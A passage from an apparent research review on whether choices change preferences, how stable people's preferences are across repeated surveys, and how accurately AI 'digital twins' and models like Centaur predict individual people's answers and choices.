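Other studies suggest that the effect can be brief. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an experiment by Elaine Walster on choices between jobs, in which the change had disappeared after 90 minutes. Sharot and colleagues also cite work by Vroom and Deci in which people's inflated opinion of the option they had chosen fell after they experienced it, though their lower opinion of the rejected option persisted. Ingrid's week at the lake probably changed her tastes more than booking it did.

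### A test with real money

No participants in the two holiday studies went on a holiday as part of the research. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) instead used bets that paid real money, and measured later choices rather than ratings. They registered their plan, and the journal reviewed it, before they collected any data.

To control what people chose without deceiving them, the experiment used pairs of bets in which one was plainly better. One target bet offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants saw it next to a plainly worse bet, such as one with the same odds but a top prize of £4.50, and nearly all of them chose the target. Others saw it next to a plainly better bet, and nearly all of them rejected it. A computer randomly decided who saw which pair, so these choices revealed nothing about anyone's taste for risk.

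Everyone then chose between the target and a new bet that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. If choosing the target had made people like it more, those who had chosen it before should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it. Each participant did this with eight targets, and the researchers paid out on one of the participant's sixteen choices, selected at random.

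Alós-Ferrer and Granic recruited 840 people and set aside 120 of them as a baseline group that did not see the targets until the final choices. As planned, they excluded anyone who had ever picked a plainly worse bet, which left 586 people in the main comparison and 95 in the baseline group.

| Earlier experience of the target bets | Average number of times people picked the target, out of 8 |
|---|---|
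| Had chosen them | 6.05 |
| Had rejected them | 6.02 |
| Had never seen them | 6.06 |

In four of the eight final pairs, people had to trade a higher average payout against more risk, so a small push from the earlier choice was most likely to matter there. In these pairs, people who had chosen the target before picked it 72%, 63%, 47% and 58% of the time, and those who had rejected it picked it 71%, 60%, 47% and 55% of the time. This slight lean towards the earlier choice is well within what chance would produce. Across all eight pairs, the estimated effect was 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points either way. The result was much the same when the excluded participants were included.

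The sample was large enough to make this null result informative. Alós-Ferrer and Granic aimed for 650 people, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, half the size that Enisman and colleagues found. They ended up with slightly fewer, but an effect of 0.40 would almost certainly have shown up.

The two findings can both be right, because the studies tested different kinds of choice. Somebody who picks a top prize of £4.70 over one of £4.50 at the same odds gives up nothing and has no reason to think about what she wants. In Brehm's method, people choose between things they like about equally, each of which usually has something the other lacks. Alós-Ferrer and Granic draw this distinction and leave open whether choices that involve a trade-off change preferences. The bets also came with every relevant fact, whereas people given a name such as Greece have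 to imagine a great deal. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that choosing alone does not alter preferences between simple bets, but it provides little evidence about choices like the one between Garda and Como.

### How a hard choice could change values

Some recent work attributes the effect to what people think about during a hard choice. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't decide it, so she considers which is healthier and takes the orange. Health is still on her mind when she rates the snacks again, so she rates the orange higher. If the choice had been easy, she would have made it before thinking about health, and her ratings wouldn't have changed.

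Lee and Pezzulo put this into a *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decisions in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. In a simplified form, with E for the evidence in favour of the orange, each moment of thought changes it as follows:

E(next) = E(now) + a × (taste gap) + b × (health gap) + noise

The gaps are the orange's score minus the chocolate's, and a and b are the weights the person gives to taste and health. She takes the orange if E reaches an upper limit and the chocolate if it reaches a lower one. Suppose both snacks score 8 for taste, the orange scores 7 for health and the chocolate 2, and a and b are both 0.1. Taste adds nothing to E, so E changes only with the noise until health comes to mind. E then rises by 0.5 a step on average, and if the upper limit is 10, she chooses the orange after about twenty more steps.

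They compared the model with data from 457 people who had rated snacks for overall value, pleasure and nutrition, chosen between pairs of them, and rated them again. The average spread was 0.08 after hard choices and −0.02 after easy ones. On the same scale, the typical gap between the two snacks in a pair was 0.21, so the spread after hard choices was less than half the typical gap. The model produced the right pattern but too large a spread after hard choices, 0.23.

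The pattern alone is weak support for the explanation, because a version of the model without separate attributes also produced a spread from noise, as Izuma and Murayama's simulation had. Better evidence comes from the larger spread people showed when the two snacks had different strengths, for example when one was tastier and the other healthier. Only the versions with separate attributes reproduced this. Some of the 0.08 may also be an artefact, since the data came from Brehm's three steps without a group of late choosers. Lee and Pezzulo reply that, in an earlier analysis, the ratings people gave after choosing contained more information about their choices than the ratings they gave before, which noise alone would not produce.

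Their account does not need cognitive dissonance, and other evidence for that theory has also weakened. In a different classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion and then move towards the view they defended. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* concludes that it is questionable whether this method provides robust evidence for dissonance.

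In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in value over a long series of choices. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. Participants chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Some pairs came up twice, and people were less likely to repeat their choice when more trials separated the two. Random noise around fixed values would not produce this pattern, so at least part of the inconsistency came from values changing gradually during a single session.

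To track the changes, Zylberberg and colleagues raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount after each choice and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The amount that best fitted people's choices was 18 cents on average. Suppose someone prices pretzels at $1.50 and raisins at $1.60 but then picks the pretzels. The pretzels' value rises to $1.68 and the raisins' falls to $1.42. If she next chooses between the pretzels and a $1.60 biscuit, her original prices predict that she will pick the biscuit, but the updated values predict the pretzels. The updated values predicted both people's choices and how long they took to decide better than their stated prices did.

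Chen and Risen's objection applies here too, since the rule might only be correcting inaccurate prices. To test this, Zylberberg and colleagues applied the rule to the choices in reverse order. If the true values had never changed, the order should have made no difference, but the rule worked better in the original order. They got the same result with data from another laboratory, but not with a third dataset, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

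These tests show that values changed, but not that choosing changed them. Someone who starts to crave salt will pick salty snacks for a while, and the rule will register a rise in value after each choice even though the craving came first. Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which a snack's value drifts while a person thinks about it, then resumes from where it left off the next time she sees it. In this model, the choice itself has no effect on value. When they applied their rule to choices simulated with the model, they again found increases of about the same size. They say they cannot tell whether the change happens during deliberation or after the decision. The 18 cents is therefore an estimate of how much values change around the time of a choice, and choosing may cause only some of that change.

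### Whether a model could anticipate the change

For an assistant, these effects would matter mainly when its user is undecided. If Ingrid is torn between Garda and Como, even a slight change in her preferences could decide which one she picks next time. But because she likes them almost equally, a wrong pick by the assistant would make little difference to her, at least by her own ratings before the choice.

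People's preferences tend to shift towards what they chose, and the direction is regular enough on average to build into a model. In the snack experiment, the best-fitting change was towards the chosen option for all 30 participants. A record of Ingrid's choices should therefore stay a reasonable guide to her preferences, while ratings she gave before choosing become less accurate. The model needs only a starting estimate of her preferences, a list of her choices and one number for the size of the change. An assistant that handles Ingrid's bookings already has the list, so it could apply the model without watching her between bookings.

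Individual cases are much less regular. Lee and Pezzulo note that ratings often move closer together after a choice instead of further apart, and that the shift seems to peak during deliberation and partly fade by the time people rate the options again. They also expect it to be hard to predict which attribute will gain importance, because that depends on both the options and the person's goal. If Ingrid picks Garda over Como, her assistant can guess that she now likes Garda a little more. It can't tell from the booking whether she chose Garda for the quiet, the price or the shorter journey, and each reason would suggest a different holiday next year. It could ask her why she chose Garda.

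## Repeated surveys of the same people

An answer from Ingrid is useful only if she would give much the same one next month. Suppose she tells her assistant in March that she chose Lake Garda for the quiet, and in June that she chose it for the price. Her priorities may have changed, or she may have answered carelessly once. Two answers aren't enough to tell which, but surveys that ask many people the same questions several times can partly separate real changes from random error.

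### Telling noise from drift

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that everyone has a fixed preference but gives the wrong answer with probability e each time. A person's answers on two occasions differ if she slips exactly once. She can slip on the first occasion or on the second, and each case has probability e(1 − e), so

P(two answers differ) = 2e(1 − e)

With a slip rate of 10%, about 18% of answers (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) would differ between two surveys even if nobody had changed their mind. That share would be the same whether the surveys were a day or ten years apart, because slips do not accumulate.

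Real changes do accumulate. Suppose a share D of people have reversed their preference by the time of the second survey. At the same slip rate, they give the same answer twice only 18% of the time, while everyone else does so 82% of the time. Overall,

agreement = 0.82(1 − D) + 0.18D = 0.82 − 0.64D

If 5% of people have switched after a year, agreement falls from 82% to about 79%. If 25% have switched after ten years, it falls to 66%. Disagreement shortly after the first survey measures noise, and any further fall in agreement measures drift.

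A third interview is another way to tell real change from noise. If noise were the only cause, half of the people whose answers changed between the first two interviews would keep the new answer in the third and half would return to the old one, because the error is as likely to have been in the first interview as in the second. If more than half keep the new answer, some of them have really changed.

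Neither test picks up changes that are real but brief. In a survey, Ingrid's lunchtime wish for a sandwich would look like noise.

### Moral choices over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kind of pairwise comparison that AI systems learn from. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Each patient's profile listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, with sessions about 45 hours apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

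Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four against four. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was lowest for the easy ones.

To get those percentages, Keswani and colleagues found each person's most common answer to a pair, then calculated the share of that person's six to ten answers that differed from it. The percentages are therefore close to the slip rate e, not to the chance that a person's answers on two occasions will differ. The formula converts 6% to 20% into disagreement of roughly 11% to 32% between two occasions. The conversion is rough because people differ a good deal in how often they slip.

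They argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it rose with the difficulty of the choice, the number of features a person used and the time she took. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because someone with fixed priorities would also choose less consistently when the options are close. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with fixed scores picks the lower-scoring option 12% of the time when the gap between scores is 2 and 38% of the time when it is 0.5.

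Comparing sessions gives better evidence of drift. For each person, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session's choices and checked how often that person's models made the same predictions about 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement, corrected for chance, fell as the gap between sessions grew, as expected if people's priorities were drifting. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the length of the gap accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement.

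Even a perfectly steady person would not produce identical models, because 60 choices are too few to pin a model down. An earlier and smaller study, by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much this matters. In its main experiment, 52 people answered similar kidney questions in up to ten sessions. They gave their usual answer 99% of the time in easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in hard ones. Few of the departures were misclicks, since a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. Here is how often the fitted models agreed:

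| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 73% |
| The same person in two sessions | 80% |
| A simulated person who always applies one rule | 89% |

Across sessions, the participants resembled themselves only a little more than they resembled strangers. Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between the participants' 80% and the simulated person's 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person never made mistakes, and someone with fixed priorities who occasionally did would also have scored below 89%. The gap therefore combines random mistakes with any real change in how people decide.

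People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants according to whether their answers and their fitted models were steadier than the median. When a neural network was trained on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Noise alone could explain these differences, but it less easily explains why, in three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group increased as more questions passed since training. That increase requires either drift in preferences or answers that become more careless as a study goes on.

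The same doubt applies to people with steady answers, who tended to use fewer features in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered to them or become tired. An assistant should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but a record of choices would look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

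Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers may be noisier still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Agreement would also be 68% if their preferences never changed but they picked the answer they liked less 20% of the time by mistake. With so few people, the margin of error is at least ten points either way. The study also counted a change from a preference to "about the same" as disagreement.

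Developers can seldom use their own data to check whether raters are consistent over time. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the widely used feedback datasets rarely include the same person rating the same answer twice. In one dataset that does, a rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same reply, which merely repeated the prompt.

### Attitudes to risk and patience

Two weeks is too short to show whether preferences last. The longest intervals come from research on risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people, some of whom answered again after as long as 20 years. It reports correlations, which measure how well people keep their places relative to one another. A correlation of 1 means the order is preserved, and 0 means the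 first answers don't help predict the second. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not change.

To separate noise from drift, they fitted a model with three parameters. In a common form, the expected correlation after t years is

r(t) = R × (1 − C + C × S^t)

R is the *reliability*, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. C is the share of the remaining differences that is open to change, and S is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. With a reliability of 0.61 and, for illustration, a C of 0.4 and an S of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.56 after one year and 0.39 after ten, and would level off at about 0.37. Random error keeps the correlation below 1 even over very short intervals, and real change makes it decline from there.

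The three kinds of measure had very different starting levels:

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) | Range across areas of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | 0.52 for work to 0.66 for recreation |
| Reported frequency | How often did you drink alcohol last week? | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking |
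| Choice task | Which of these lotteries do you want? | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment |

Correlations for stated attitudes and reported frequencies fell substantially as the interval between surveys grew, so there was some drift. Stated attitudes were most stable in middle age. Correlations for choice tasks fell less, but they were already low. At a reliability of 0.25, even an immediate repeat would produce a largely different ranking of people from cautious to bold.

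In these surveys, people's general descriptions of themselves were far more repeatable than their choices between lotteries. This casts some doubt on the idea that choices reveal what people want more accurately than their words do. The difference may arise partly because people sum up years of experience when they describe themselves, whereas a lottery task records a few unfamiliar decisions and also depends on how good they are with numbers.

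Different measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Bagaïni and colleagues found that poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures matched, so noise is not the main reason for the mismatch. People may have no single attitude to risk that all these measures capture. An assistant that learned how much risk Ingrid accepts when driving would have little basis for choosing her investments.

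Patience, the willingness to wait for a larger reward, can change within days. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of the risk and time preferences of 2,266 people during 2020. In its main method, people divided money between an earlier and a later date, with a bonus for waiting. Patience and caution both changed from day to day, partly in line with Dutch hospital admissions for COVID-19, although averages for whole survey rounds suggested stability. Random errors in people's answers would not follow hospital admissions, so at least some of the change was real. Anyone who read the news could have predicted part of it without observing the participants. The study does not show whether patient people stay patient for years.

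### Political and social attitudes

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewed some of its participants three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 of its questions and scales, from the years 2006 to 2014, to find out whether changed answers last. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

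expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable the answers are overall. φ, the weight on the more recent answer, distinguishes temporary changes from lasting ones. If people vary around a fixed baseline, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer is more informative and φ rises towards 1. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the questions gave no evidence of lasting change.

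One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If these changes were only noise, about 129 of those people would have given the new answer again at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as the number who showed lasting change.

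That subtraction probably gives too low a figure. If L people really changed and all kept their new answer, only the other 257 − L would split evenly. Then L + (257 − L)/2 = 147, so L is about 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The same correction would double their other estimates, from under 1% to under 2% on most questions and from 5% to 10% at most. Lasting change would still be uncommon over two years. A slip rate of 6% would produce about as many changed answers as the 257 observed, which were 11% of the total.

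Much of the disagreement between people's earlier and later answers in such surveys also appears within two weeks, since people who retake the General Social Survey after that time repeat only 79.5% of their answers. A fixed baseline doesn't show that someone has a firm opinion, because in this model a person who has never thought about a topic and answers at random also has a perfectly fixed baseline. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* treats the firmness of opinions as a separate question, and examines 544 survey items to see whether people hold durable opinions or form temporary ones from the considerations they have in memory.

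Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a method that uses all three answers more fully. They analysed each question separately in each group of participants, which gave 536 cases. A fixed baseline fitted better in 71% of cases, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Their method can detect that some people changed, but not how many, and it can miss rare changes.

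Studies that follow people for longer find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running surveys in five countries and finds that adults change in lasting ways, though the changes are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* finds that change was common but usually small across 609 questions from seven surveys. It suggests that researchers had seemed to disagree because some had asked whether people change at all and paid too little attention to how much.

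On some topics, people are more likely to change their views at certain ages. Kiley and Vaisey found, for example, that only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change in whether they thought most people can be trusted. A few questions showed the opposite pattern, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because people seldom think about this until they have to. An assistant could reasonably recheck such views more often at the ages when they tend to change.

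### From survey answers to everyday choices

The preferences that last for years are mostly broad attitudes and established habits. Views on civil liberties, gender roles and trust are among the most settled, and smoking is the most repeatable risk measure. Patience and caution can shift within days, and some of those shifts reverse. People may never have had settled preferences between lotteries, closely matched kidney patients or slightly different chatbot answers. Their choices already vary the first time the question is repeated, and a longer wait adds comparatively little variation. The surveys of these choices fit Slovic's account of constructed preferences.

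An assistant's work doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Kiley and Vaisey note that they can't draw conclusions from their data about matters such as taste in music. In the later analysis, only three questions showed lasting change in every group of participants, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. Lasting change appeared in 50% of the cases about religious behaviour and 41% of those about social behaviour, but in no more than 14% of those about civil liberties. Bookings and purchases are more like going to bars than like views on free speech, so the stability of people's opinions may be a poor guide to the stability of what they buy.

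Some of this lasting change may have causes other than taste, as Stigler and Becker would expect. Vaisey and Kiley point out that a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, and that someone who stops going to bars may have had a baby or moved to a village.

Surveys also repeat the same question, while everyday choices involve changing prices, companions and recent experiences. If Ingrid always wanted a lake after a busy winter and a city after a quiet one, researchers who asked her only "city or lake?" each spring would record an unstable preference. They would have to ask about her winter too to find the pattern.

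## Tests of how well AI can predict individuals

If Ingrid tends to want a lake after a busy winter, a system with enough information about her might predict her answer without asking. Researchers test this kind of prediction with *digital twins*, AI simulations of particular people. They give a language model information about a person, leaving out the answers it has to predict. Then they ask it the questions the person answered and compare the two sets of answers.

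### A two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large studies of digital twins, revised in November 2026 with a newer AI model. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed another research project's script and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The script began by asking for the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a 44-question personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

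Park and colleagues made several twins of each participant by giving the language model Claude Opus 5.5 different information about that person. Some twins had only demographic facts, such as age and race. Others had the interview transcript, and the most detailed had the transcript and the person's survey answers. Before asking a twin a survey question, the researchers removed that question and its answer from the twin's information. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

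The table shows how often each method matched the participant's original answer. The *modal baseline* is the accuracy of always predicting the group's most common answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal baseline | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
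| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic facts barely helped distinguish one person's answers from another's, while the interview added nine points. Park and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model an extra advantage by training it on other participants' answers to the same questions. When they trained it with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, so most of its success came from the detailed information about each person.

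The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, since it would have to skip some subjects entirely.

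### Two ways to score the same result

People repeated only 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks, because of some mixture of noise and drift, so nobody should expect a twin to match all of them. One way to allow for this is to divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

72.8 / 79.5 = 92%

Earlier versions of the study, which used an older model, reported about 85% on this measure. The modal baseline scores 75% on the same measure without any information about individuals, so such figures can make the twin seem to capture more about each person than it does. If 95% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can be right about nearly all of them by predicting that answer for everyone.

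The alternative is to start from the modal baseline and calculate how much of the distance to people's own consistency the twin covers:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%

This second figure is the relevant one for judging how well a twin predicts individuals. A method that gives every participant the same answer can at best match the modal baseline, so a twin can beat it only by distinguishing between participants.

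Even the 67% figure may overstate the twin's performance, because a prediction can match people's answers more often than they match their own. When someone answers a question twice, either answer may be a slip, but a prediction is compared with only one answer. If all the disagreement came from slips on questions with two options, 79.5% agreement would imply a slip rate of about 12%. Someone who knew every participant's true preference would then match 88% of their answers, and the twin would have closed only 46% of the gap between the baseline and that limit. This estimate is rough, since many of the questions have more than two options and a few people may have changed their minds.

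Park and colleagues also compared the twins of 200 participants with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Demographic twins matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person they represented only 61% of the time. Twins with both interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The detailed information therefore moved the twins' answers away from the generic ones.

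### Personality tests and games for money

The personality test measures five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Demographic twins missed people's scores by 0.65 points on average, no better than giving everyone the group's average. Twins with interviews and surveys missed by 0.47, and the participants differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30. The detailed information again closed about half of the gap between the demographic twins' error and the participants' own inconsistency.

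The twins look more accurate when judged by correlation, which was 0.73 for demographic twins, 0.86 for the most detailed twins and 0.95 for people's own retest. The correlation measures how well a twin reproduces the pattern of a person's five scores, and these patterns are similar across people, since people tend to rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. That is probably why demographic twins reached 0.73 even though their errors were no smaller than those from using the average.

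The games are the only part of the study in which participants' answers affected what they earned. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. The other games test whether people trust a partner, return that trust and contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting that each person would make the group's average choice gave an error of 0.28. The error was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys, so two hours of conversation did not make the predictions more accurate. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

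The twins erred partly because they chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did, which researchers call *hyper-rationality*. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer. If one answer for everyone comes that close to people's own consistency, knowing more about each person can't reduce the error much further. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves without capturing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

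They propose adding records of what people actually do, and cite work by Shaikh and colleagues in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. Recording computer use might work better than an interview, but it is much closer to the monitoring that critics fear. Ingrid's past bookings would be a more limited record of real choices.

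### Twins built from 500 survey answers

Park and two of his co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, so results from other groups are especially useful. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to written questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They tested the twins on classic experiments about errors in judgement and on a pricing survey covering 40 products. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% when the people themselves were retested two weeks later and 59.2% for random answers.

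These percentages are not comparable with Park's because the scoring gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%, but would have scored zero under Park's survey scoring. The twins scored 88% of what people scored on their own retest, but random answers would have scored 72% on that measure.

Some of the errors were large and consistently in one direction. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. An assistant that followed the twins' answers would have accepted the vaccine on behalf of hundreds of people who did not want it.

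Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a harder test. A few months after the original surveys, they invited the participants back for 19 new studies, whose designs and main measures they had registered in advance. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Accuracy again includes partial credit:

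| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation is high if people who gave higher answers to a question than other participants also have twins who gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. Compared with using demographics alone, using the 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat but made no clear difference to accuracy.

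Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while fuller twins answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the fuller twins put the two people in the right order. An advertiser could use such a ranking to find the customers most likely to book a lake holiday. Ingrid's assistant must instead rank several holidays for one person, and the fact that she likes lakes more than her neighbour does would not show whether she prefers lakes to cities.

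Better AI models might predict more from the same answers, but there is evidence that the answers themselves limit accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using the 500 answers and up to 650 other participants' responses to the question it had to predict. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Twins built on newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not beat GPT-4.1's best correlation of 0.232. Noise in the participants' own responses may also have kept the correlations low, but Peng and colleagues compared the twins with random answers and less detailed personas, not with a retest of the new questions.

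AI predicts people much better when the questions resemble the information it has about them. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 of its questions. The best correlation between people and their twins was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng's studies. The survey covers matters such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer can often be predicted from another. Twins given answers to all the available questions did not do much better than twins given about three quarters of them.

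This could explain much of the difference between Park's results and Peng's. Park's twins predicted people's answers about politics, religion and family from their other answers on the same topics, whereas Peng's had to predict reactions to new situations from general personality and reasoning tests. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting someone's exercise habits. A few questions about holidays would probably help Ingrid's assistant more than a two-hour life story.

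### Accurate averages with the wrong individuals

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows why matching a group's average behaviour is weak evidence that digital twins can predict individuals. Companies that sell simulated respondents can point to experiments in which twins achieve this kind of match. The paper reanalyses 12 experiments from the *Twin-2K-500* data, in each of which different participants saw different versions of a question.

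In the framing experiment, people take more risks when a question describes the outcomes as losses than when it describes the same outcomes as gains. The difference between the two versions was 0.76 standard deviations among the participants and 0.94 among their twins, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But among people who had seen the same version, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.003) between how much risk a participant took and how much their twin took.

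Shuffling the twins' answers among the people who saw the same version would produce the same result, because it would leave the averages unchanged while assigning each answer to a random person. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028, and only two of the twelve correlations were above 0.10. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

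These twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and each experiment used very few answers per person, so the data were noisy. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more favourable test, using newer models to predict how Democrats and Republicans rated each other, where a person's party is directly relevant. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22 within the groups. This is a clear improvement but still leaves about 95% of the differences between members of the same group unexplained.

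### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

Researchers can also train a model on people's choices rather than on what they say about themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments for *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). In one common type of experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and gradually learns which pays better. Binz and colleagues wrote out every experiment as text and trained Meta's language model Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and the same person's earlier choices.

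They kept back 10% of the participants for testing and scored the models with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit reward functions to comparisons, where lower is better. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for the individual experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, while the other two gave about 57% and 56%. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

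Centaur's success is good evidence that choices follow patterns a model can learn from other people. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because Llama was also given each person's earlier choices, and Centaur's improvement over it came from training on everyone else's. When Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT.

In a follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested whether personal facts would help. They inserted a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. Across a range of models, the effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Such facts evidently add little when predicting choices like which slot machine someone will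 try next. They were much less detailed than Park's interviews, though, so the result does not rule out a benefit from richer information.

An assistant with a list of Ingrid's bookings is in a somewhat similar position to Centaur, since both have a person's earlier choices of the same kind as the one they must predict. The main difference is that Centaur's participants had made their earlier choices in the same session, whereas Ingrid's last booking may be a year old.

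### Later answers and changes of mind

In most of these studies, "prediction" means filling in an answer that the person gave at about the same time as the information used to predict it. Park's participants took the surveys soon after the interview. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers scored the twins against answers given two weeks later, but two weeks is too short for most attitudes to change. Peng's new studies came months later, but they asked new questions, so they can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the unfamiliar material.

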